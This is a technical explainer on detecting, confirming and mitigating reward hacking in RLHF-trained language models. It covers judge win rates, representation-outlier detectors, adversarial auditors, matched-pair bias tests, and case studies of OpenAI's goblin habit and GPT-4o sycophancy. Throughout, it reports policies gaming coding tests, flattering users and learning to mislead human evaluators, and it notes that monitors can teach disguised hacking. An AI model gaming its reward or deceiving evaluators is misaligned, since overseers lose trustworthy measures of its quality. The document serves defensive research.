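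Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from different points in training. The policies improved significantly, but the workers' ratings didn't match the gains the reward model predicted. Human comparison is more reliable than a second reward model, but slower and more expensive.

### Reading the highest-reward samples

Reading responses can show what has changed in them, in addition to the change in quality that a judge measures. The responses with the highest rewards are the best to read because overrated responses are concentrated among them.

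Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw, and every flawed response scores in the top 1%. A reader who picks 50 responses at random has about a 5% chance of seeing the flaw. Among the top 1%, one response in ten is flawed, so a reader who picks 50 from that group will almost certainly see it.

Reward model scores aren't comparable across prompts, so developers who sort all responses by reward may find only the prompts that the model scores highly whatever the answer. They should first subtract the reference model's average score for the same prompt from each response's score. Including some high-scoring responses from the reference model also helps whoever reads the samples tell whether a pattern is new.

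In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a policy had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Under PPO with no KL penalty, its accuracy quickly fell to zero because the reward model scored correct solutions higher than failures, but not by enough. An attempt to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 6 ended at 22 and scored 3.3, and another attempt ended at 23 instead of 24 and scored 4.2. Correct solutions to two other puzzles scored 6.0 and 8.9. Later in training, the policy tended to repeat wrong answers that received moderate to high rewards.

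### Comparing the curves and deciding when to stop

Plotting the judge's win rate against the proxy reward shows how much real improvement each extra point of reward brings. If the win rate stops rising while the reward climbs, the policy may be gaining reward only from the reward model's errors, or the judge may be unable to detect further improvement. This pattern is a reason to read more samples. If the win rate falls by more than its margin of error, overoptimization is the likely explanation.

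A second useful plot shows the proxy reward against the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship for much of training, and hoped that such regularities could help detect unexpected behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found the relationship weak in smaller models. A straight line does not guarantee quality, because the proxy reward can keep following it after the gold reward has begun to fall.

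A plateau in the proxy reward is an unreliable signal to stop training. Dong and colleagues treated a run as converged when its reward had fluctuated around the same level for three iterations, but in their test with weak reward models, the gold reward sometimes fell while the proxy reward was level. Final proxy reward is also an unreliable basis for choosing between runs, since Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty lowered the reward but raised the win rate.

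The stopping rule therefore has to depend on the independent judge. Suppose developers test the policy on 400 prompts every 50 updates, and decide to stop when the win rate is at least 5 points below its best value twice in a row. If the results are 58%, 64%, 66%, 63%, 60% and 57%, they stop at the sixth test and return to the checkpoint from the third. It's important to write the rule down beforehand, because the proxy reward may still be rising when they should stop, and they may be tempted to continue.

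The highest measured win rate among checkpoints is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best would appear almost 5 percentage points better than average on 400 prompts. A final comparison on new prompts gives a fairer estimate. Confirming after an alarm that the policy has exploited the reward model takes further tests, but pausing early usually loses little quality, because quality changes little around its peak.

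### The RAFT results as a monitoring exercise

For their main results, Dong and colleagues evaluated three models without human judgement on 4,608 held-out prompts: the SFT model, the same model after PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and the same model after RAFT with K = 32 and a temperature of 1. They measured perplexity on about 6,000 human-preferred responses.

| | SFT model | PPO | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
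| Average proxy reward | 0.772 | 2.077 | 2.294 |
| Perplexity on human-preferred responses | 3.781 | 4.156 | 4.031 |
| Unique word pairs in all responses | 110,759 | 102,437 | 123,576 |
| Distinct word pairs as a share of all pairs | 0.250 | 0.262 | 0.258 |
| Word variety in segments of fixed length | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.611 |
| Average response length | 145.4 | 127.8 | 156.2 |

The first signal to track is the reward. If the gains were the same on every prompt, the reward model would predict that people prefer PPO's responses to the SFT model's 79% of the time, and RAFT's 82% of the time. But both policies score above the responses that annotators preferred in HH-RLHF, which average 1.873. The reward alone can't show whether the policies' responses are really better than those or the policies have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

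Perplexity rose by 10% under PPO and 7% under RAFT. The SFT model had been trained on human-preferred responses from the same dataset, so almost any later change would make it worse at predicting them. Perplexity would also rise if a policy learned to write better answers than the annotators had seen. The figures suggest that neither policy lost its basic language ability, but they don't show that either policy's answers improved.

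Word variety in segments of fixed length didn't change under PPO and rose slightly under RAFT, so there is little sign here that either policy collapsed into a few patterns. Measures that depend on response length are harder to interpret. The number of unique word pairs fell under PPO, but its responses were also 12% shorter, and shorter text contains fewer different pairs. A developer who had logged only this count might have raised a false alarm. The share of distinct pairs rose under PPO, but that measure tends to favour shorter text.

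These numbers can't be used to tell whether the answers are better or the policy is exploiting the reward model in ways that are hard to detect. To check this, Dong and colleagues used the human comparisons described earlier and similar comparisons by GPT-4, both on 100 prompts. The table gives RAFT's wins, losses and ties, and the win rate predicted from the difference in average reward.

| RAFT (K = 32) against | Predicted win rate | Human verdicts | GPT-4 verdicts |
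|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 55% | 66–14–20 | 65–32–3 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 53% | 44–32–24 | 69–28–3 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 54% | 40–24–36 | 48–37–15 |

People and GPT-4 both favoured the policy with the higher proxy reward in all three comparisons. Length could explain part of that preference, because RAFT's responses were about 22% longer than the first PPO policy's, and both judges may favour more detailed answers.

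The second PPO policy had a higher perplexity than the first (4.469 against 4.156) and slightly fewer unique word pairs, but it did better against RAFT in the human comparison. GPT-4's evaluation gave the opposite result, and 100 prompts are too few to be conclusive, but the human comparison suggests that higher perplexity does not always mean lower quality.

These comparisons leave out the SFT model. RAFT could have won every one even if both algorithms had made the responses worse than the SFT model's, as long as PPO's were worse still. The judges' preferences therefore support the claim that RAFT did better than PPO here, but not that either algorithm improved on the SFT model. Including the SFT model in every evaluation would show whether either one did.

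### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Outside judges examine only the text of a response, but some newer detectors use the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that reward-hacking responses look unusual in this representation even when their scores are high.

InfoRM is a reward model that compresses each response before scoring it. Training aims to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. With $X$ for the response, $S$ for the compressed representation and $Y$ for the annotators' preference, the objective is

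$$\max \; I(S;Y) - \alpha\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the compression. The first term rewards information about the preference. The second penalizes details of the response that have nothing to do with it.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM by repeating the gold-and-proxy design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold model based on Vicuna-7B. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose, especially when they flipped 25% of the labels. Both scores kept rising throughout the runs that used InfoRM.

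The InfoRM paper reports that overoptimization coincided with many outliers in the reward model's compressed representation. Its Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the SFT model's in that representation. A sharp increase is a warning of overoptimization that developers can use without a gold reward model.

The index has no natural alarm level. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test. They record the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the SFT model's responses in the compressed representation. For a new response with representation $h$, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance,

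$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions. If the SFT responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each distance corresponds to a probability. In two dimensions, for example, only 1% of ordinary responses would have a $D^2$ above 9.2. The method flags responses below a chosen probability, such as 1%, and reports the flagged share as the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

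At that threshold, about 1% of the SFT model's own responses should be outliers. If the share rises to 20% during training, the responses have changed substantially. Miao and colleagues found that exploited responses consistently appeared as outliers across 4 language models and 15 datasets. They propose using the share of outliers to tune settings and decide when to stop training early. GPT-4 identified the exploited responses in these tests, so the evidence depends partly on its judgement.

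Miao and colleagues did not see the same outliers in reward models without the compression step, so developers have to train an InfoRM model to use this method. An outlier also isn't necessarily a bad response, because a policy that learns a new and better way to answer will move away from the SFT model too. An ordinary-looking answer with a false claim may not be an outlier.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

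A detector can also learn from examples of exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a policy trained to get high rewards while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a response is genuine from the reward model's internal representation of it.

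The Auditor's genuine examples are human-preferred responses that also pass a task-specific check. Its exploitative examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. To select suspicious ones, Beigi and colleagues compute

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the human-preferred one. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's representation, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred response does. $S$ is high when a response earns an unusually high reward in a way that doesn't resemble what annotators preferred.

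After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with PPO. They multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate, so a suspicious response gets little reward. The table shows their results with Llama-3.1-8B, including a policy trained with InfoRM. Sycophancy is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it exploits tests instead of solving the problem.

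| | SFT model | PPO | PPO with InfoRM | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| Average length on a summarization task (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 206 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.1% | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three problems, though code gaming remained almost five times as common as in the SFT model. The policy passed 38.4% of held-out programming tests, compared with 37.1% after ordinary PPO. These results are indirect evidence that the Auditor detects reward hacking, since they measure the trained policy rather than how often the Auditor labels a response correctly.

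Exploitation spread between tasks in these experiments. A Hacker trained only to game coding tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Developers who find one kind of exploitation therefore have a reason to check for others.

Once the Auditor affects the reward, it is part of what the policy optimizes. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because it was trained against a Hacker that was trained to evade it. A separate judge is still necessary because the policy may find weaknesses that the Hacker missed.

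### Predicting when hacking will start

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn that using a monitor in the reward can teach models to disguise their hacking. They instead propose predicting, before an expensive run, when hacking will become dominant. They define this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit a loophole.

SimHack is a small simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct, hacking or other response to each training prompt. It draws simulated responses and updates the probabilities using rules learned from earlier runs. A rewarded hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others.

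Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. They fitted the simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight training configurations of a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each configuration were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

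The runs also showed that a policy that hacks more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Using more samples per prompt or starting with easy problems could bring the onset forward. RAFT might show a similar effect with K samples per prompt, but these experiments did not include RAFT.

Deng and colleagues tested SimHack on rewards that came from compiling code and running tests with deliberate loopholes, not on learned reward models. A program labelled each response as a hack or not. Learned reward models come with no comparable label, so developers would need a reliable way to recognize exploitation before they could use SimHack to predict when it will start.

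## Confirming exploitation and locating the flaw

A falling win rate or a jump in response length can have causes unrelated to the reward model, such as a fault in the training code. A developer who assumes reward hacking too quickly may retrain a sound reward model. After an alarm, developers should therefore pause the run, save the policy with its sampled responses and scores, and rule out other explanations before retraining the reward model.

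### Conditions that look like reward hacking

The conditions in the table either resemble reward hacking or hide it.

| Condition | What developers see | Observation that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable optimization | Quality collapses within a few updates | The reward usually falls or swings as well. In a rerun with a smaller learning rate, quality holds up at the same proxy reward |
| Coding error | The logged reward rises while responses get worse | A separate copy of the reward model gives the saved responses different scores from those in the log |
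| Lost fluency without reward gain | Repetitive or broken text | The broken responses score no higher than earlier ones |
| A judge that shares the reward model's bias | Reward and win rate rise together | Careful human readers disagree with the judge |
| Longer answers that really are better | Length and reward rise together | People still prefer the new responses over old ones of similar length |

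The rerun has to reach the same proxy reward because a smaller learning rate also slows exploitation.

Coding errors can produce fluent text that is consistently bad. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it finished. Scoring a few saved responses outside the training code would have exposed the error, because the reward model rated such text very low.

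A biased judge is harder to spot because it makes exploitation look like progress. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial language models to choose between a neutral response and a version that flattered the user. The models chose flattery about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If a reward model also favours flattery, such a judge will rate the resulting flattery as an improvement.

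Length should be checked separately. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), policies trained with PPO wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. Controlling for length lowered the policies' win rate against the references by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the largest policy's summaries about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

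A feature can also spread without any error in the reward model if it happens to accompany good responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI", then applied best-of-n sampling with four independent reward models. Given two similar texts, all four models tended to prefer the one without the word. Yet the word became more common as n grew, because the responses that contained it were better in other ways. A feature's high frequency among selected responses is therefore a reason to test whether the reward model favors it when the responses' other qualities are held fixed.

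### Blind human comparison

Developers first test whether quality has fallen. They sample responses to the same few hundred prompts from the checkpoint with the best win rate so far and the one that set off the alarm. People compare the responses in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which.

If the later checkpoint has the higher reward but people clearly prefer the earlier one, the policy has overoptimized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found this pattern by training policies with KL penalties of different strengths and having labelers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

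If people like both checkpoints equally, the policy may still be exploiting an error, so developers should then test individual features. If people prefer the later checkpoint, the alarm was probably false, provided they can recognize a good response.

Human evaluators sometimes can't tell whether a policy's answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to decide whether a policy had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The evaluators didn't know whether the answer came from before or after PPO. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, PPO raised the share of answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. With a reward model trained for the task, PPO raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. For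 factual tasks, developers should therefore include questions with known answers or give experts enough time to check.

Labelers can also consistently reward the wrong thing. In the 2019 experiments with the sign error, one set of policies learned to summarize by copying whole sentences. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers concluded that the labelers had not judged the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because checking for copied text is quick. In a blind comparison by the same labelers, these policies would have appeared successful. When a reward model's scores match its labelers' judgments but the developers disagree with those judgments, the flaw is in the instructions or the labelling, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce it.

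### Scoring matched pairs

Once developers suspect that a model is exploiting a feature, they can score two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the feature is simpler but unreliable. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative reviews that also contain more typos, so the difference in average score between negative and positive reviews includes the effect of the typos.

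A short program can make the edit for an emoji or a fixed phrase. Changing a feature such as tone or vagueness requires a language model to rewrite the response, and the model may change other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The 2-point rise therefore can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

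Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. They have the model restore the feature to the rewritten text and then compare the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = r(x, y'') - r(x, y').$$

Here $y'$ is the first rewrite, which removes the feature, and $y''$ is the second, which restores it. The second rewrite of the film review also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was 0. The method works if the model makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both rewrites and these changes affect the score independently of the feature.

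After this correction, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on leading reward models than a simple comparison had suggested, and concluded that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found significant length effects in all five reward models they tested. On school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model scored the longer correct answers higher, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that their reward model favours length just because older ones did.

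### A matched-pair test with invented numbers

Suppose a policy has started opening its answers with "Great question!", and its developers want to know whether the phrase raises the reward model's score. They take eight saved responses without the phrase, add it to each, and score both versions. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Response | Score without the phrase | Score with the phrase | Difference |
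|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The differences average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Dividing by $\sqrt{8}$ gives a standard error of 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. Eight pairs are enough because each response serves as its own control. The scores without the phrase vary by 2.5 points, but subtracting within each pair removes this variation.

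The developers then repeat the test with a neutral opening, "Here is an answer." It raises the score by only 0.05 points, so the reward model is responding to the compliment rather than to the presence of an extra sentence. They should also delete the compliment from responses where the policy included it, because adding and removing a feature can have effects of different sizes.

Scoring the compliment higher is an error only if people don't prefer it too. A gap of 0.5 points implies that people will choose the version with the compliment 62% of the time. The developers show 200 such pairs to human readers, who choose that version 46% of the time, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the reward model overrates the compliment.

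Finally, they estimate how much of the rise in reward the phrase explains. Between the two checkpoints, the share of responses containing it rose from 2% to 70%, and the average reward rose by 1.2 points. At 0.5 points per response, the phrase accounts for about $0.68 \times 0.5 = 0.34$ points, or 28% of the gain. The other 72% could come from real improvement or from flaws that nobody has tested yet.

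A reward model's strong preference can be legitimate, so it needs to be compared with human preferences. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs. For vague responses and for unnecessary jargon, they differed on more than half of the pairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes this comparison in an automated search, keeping a suspected bias only if the reward model's choice contradicts a clear human preference and its score responds to edits in both directions.

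Counting how often a feature decides the ranking is also useful. *DynaCF* (2026) removes surface features from the preferred response in a pair and records whether the reward model then prefers the other one. Developers using RAFT can do the same with their saved candidates. If removing the compliment from 500 winners lets another candidate win in 90 cases, the compliment decided 18% of the selections.

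### Regressing the score on several features

Matched pairs test one suspicion at a time. When developers have many suspicions, or none, they can fit a regression to saved responses and see which measurable properties predict the score:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + b_1\,\text{length}_{ij} + b_2\,\text{list}_{ij} + b_3\,\text{phrase}_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the listed features don't explain. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs each prompt's arbitrary score level, so the data must include several responses per prompt. The features should be easy to compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, uses the number of characters and paragraph breaks.

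Fitting the features together in one regression helps separate their effects. If lists appear to add 0.8 points on their own but only 0.1 once length is included, they score well mainly because responses with lists are longer. The regression still can't separate length from unmeasured properties such as completeness, so a large coefficient is a reason to run a matched-pair test.

Running the same analysis on human choices shows which features the reward model overvalues. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined five features and found that their average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

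They then looked for the source of these preferences in the training comparisons. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. As with length, a modest imbalance can be enough to make a reward model overvalue a feature.

Such an imbalance can arise even when every label is right. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI", GPT-4.1 acted as the annotator and preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of near-identical pairs. But because the policy's better responses tended to contain the word, 41.21% of the training pairs had it only in the chosen response, and 0.12% had it only in the rejected one. The researchers tested the resulting reward model on 1,000 new pairs with similar content. It scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of them, and the average score was 5.84 with the word and 5.23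 without it. When they mixed the imbalanced training pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, a 5% share was enough to make the word more common under best-of-n sampling. Counting the word in chosen and rejected responses would have revealed the flaw, which rereading individual labels would have missed.

### Replaying saved samples

Developers can find when the feature began to spread by counting how often it appears in the responses saved at each update. They should rescore all of these responses with one copy of the reward model, because the original scores are not comparable if the reward model changed during the run.

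A feature usually becomes noticeable long after it has begun to spread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a phrase appears in 0.5% of responses at update 100, 1% at update 150, 2% at update 200 and 4% at update 250, doubling every 50 updates. If the reference model uses the phrase in 0.125% of responses, counting backwards puts the start of the spread at update 0, so the reward model has favoured the phrase throughout the run. If the reference model's rate is 0.5%, the spread started around update 100, and developers should check what changed then, such as the prompts, the reward model or the KL coefficient.

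Developers learn the most from the counts by splitting them by prompt type and stage. If a feature first becomes more common on coding prompts, that points to the reward or data used for coding. In RAFT, if the feature is more common among the winners than among the candidates, the increase comes from selection. If it is no more common among the winners but rises after fine-tuning, the cause is more likely to be other training data or generalization from related text.

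### The goblin investigation

OpenAI used several of these tests to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked staff to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how rare the words were to begin with. The numbers didn't seem especially alarming to the company at the time.

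With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time, OpenAI split the mentions by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, explained part of this. But a habit learned from general internet trends should have been spread more evenly across personalities, and the mentions were growing from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected the training.

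OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs with these words higher. OpenAI doesn't give the size of this bonus.

The comparison used natural outputs rather than edited pairs, so the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Scoring the same outputs with the creature replaced by an ordinary noun would have shown whether the word itself raised the reward.

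The Nerdy reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common in responses without it. The investigators tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt over training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred, and describes a loop that could reinforce it. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention creatures, so the policy mentions them more often. Some of these outputs then become supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the model still more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

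OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, which Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes as banning mentions of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when the personality disappeared, but OpenAI reports no results from a model trained entirely after the fix.

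OpenAI doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or the kind of reward. The Nerdy reward could have come from a learned reward model, a language model with a rubric or something else, so the case isn't direct evidence about PPO or RAFT. It resembles the spread of emoji through Dong and colleagues' filtered dataset, since in both cases a reward favoured a surface feature and fine-tuning on the model's own outputs could pass it on. OpenAI also gives no measurement of whether answers got worse, so the evidence supports the spread of a spurious feature through training, but not overoptimization.

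### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a model with a more harmful habit that its standard tests had failed to detect. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, fully rolled out on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removed one change at a time.

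Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the user tests. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company's A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because their metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. The testers' impressions did not come from those ratings.

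By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. Developers could also have quantified the testers' concerns before the launch with a matched-pair test. In such a test, they write two replies to a user with a risky plan, one that endorses it and one that raises the obvious objection, and check which reply each reward signal scores higher.

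## Responses to detected exploitation and how well they work

Once developers confirm that a policy is exploiting its reward model, they can change the run, the training data, how they turn scores into rewards, or the reward model. Stopping a run takes minutes but does not fix the reward model's error. Correcting the reward model takes longer and may require new human comparisons.

### Early stopping and returning to a checkpoint

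The simplest response is to stop training and keep the checkpoint that an independent judge rated best. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with ordinary PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples and tested ten checkpoints. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the best checkpoint had a length-corrected win rate of 70.5% against the SFT model, but by the end of training the policy's win rate had fallen to 0.1%.

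In tests of eight methods meant to reduce reward hacking, the best checkpoints had win rates of 69% to 72%, so none clearly beat ordinary PPO stopped at the right time. DeepSeek-V3 both selected the best checkpoints and judged the benchmark, so the results would not reveal any trait of the responses that it overrates.

Early stopping can't make the policy better than it was at its peak, and the policy may already have begun to exploit the reward model by then. In the earlier "Great question!" example, returning to the first checkpoint lowers the share of responses with the phrase from 70% to 2%, but the phrase will spread again if training resumes with the same reward model. Developers who plan to continue training should therefore correct the reward first, and may prefer a checkpoint from before the phrase began to spread, even if its win rate is slightly lower.

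Developers could also correct the reward model and continue training from the exploited policy to try to undo the damage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this in simulations with four rounds of PPO and a new reward model in each round. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. When each round started from the SFT model instead, results improved every round. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't recover.

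Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples, so a policy that has almost stopped giving good answers has little to learn from. The failure is the best evidence for rolling back instead of continuing to train, although the policy had only 410 million parameters.

A rollback has to cover everything trained on or built from the exploited responses. PPO's value network has to be restored from the same checkpoint as the policy. In RAFT, the filtered datasets from later rounds have to be discarded, because fine-tuning on them would bring the exploit back.

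### Filtering the data

In RAFT, developers can remove flawed responses between sampling and fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues did this after ranking the responses in the emoji case. Filtering before ranking is usually better because RAFT then selects the best of the remaining responses.

Suppose K is 32 candidates per prompt and 10% of them contain an emoji. Removing those leaves about 29. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 29 averages 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.07 for the best of 32. If 90% contain an emoji, only about three candidates remain, the best of which averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and 3% of prompts have no candidates left. Filtering therefore works better early, while the flaw is still rare. If a program can delete the flaw cleanly, developers can also delete it from every candidate and score the edited versions, which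 keeps all 32 in the ranking.

A filter has to catch nearly all flawed responses to stop a flaw from spreading. Suppose a rare flaw always earns the highest reward, and fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of selected responses. Without a filter, each round of RAFT multiplies the flaw's frequency by about $K$, the number of responses sampled per prompt. A filter that misses a fraction $m$ of flawed responses reduces that factor to about $Km$. With $K = 32$, the flaw becomes less common only if the filter catches more than about 97% of cases.

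Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the misses are random. A filter for "Great question!" will miss "Excellent question!" every time. If the reward model overrates both phrases, the second can still become up to 32 times more common each round.

In PPO, which has no filtered dataset, developers can intervene between scoring a response and updating the policy. They can leave flagged responses out of the update, which stops PPO from reinforcing them but does little to make them less common. Lowering their reward has a stronger effect. If "Great question!" adds 0.5 points to the reward, deducting 0.5 from every response that contains it cancels the bonus, and a larger deduction trains the policy to avoid the phrase. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor is a learned version of this approach that lowers the reward of suspicious responses.

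Deleting the exploitative phrase from a response and training on the rest is harder to justify in PPO than in RAFT, because PPO's update assumes that the policy sampled the response, and the policy might have been very unlikely to generate the edited text.

There is little evidence on how well filtering works by itself. Dong and colleagues gave no figures for their filter, and OpenAI's fix for the goblin habit used a filter but also removed the reward behind the habit.

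### Bounding the reward

Developers can also keep the reward model and change how PPO uses its scores. Fu and colleagues propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares the score $r$ of the policy's response with the scores of $M$ responses from the reference model to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to one of the reference responses, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. A response that scores the same as a single reference response gets 0.5, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Increasing the lead from 6 points to 7 adds less than 0.002, so PPO has a strong incentive to improve on the reference model but almost none to pursue extreme scores.

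Fu and colleagues chose this shape because exploitation appeared at high scores. In their runs with ordinary PPO and several other methods, the win rate began to fall when the average proxy reward reached about 6. Bounding the reward also stabilized the value network.

The table compares PAR with three alternatives from the same experiment. The SFT model's win rate is 50% by definition.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate after one pass | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
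|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

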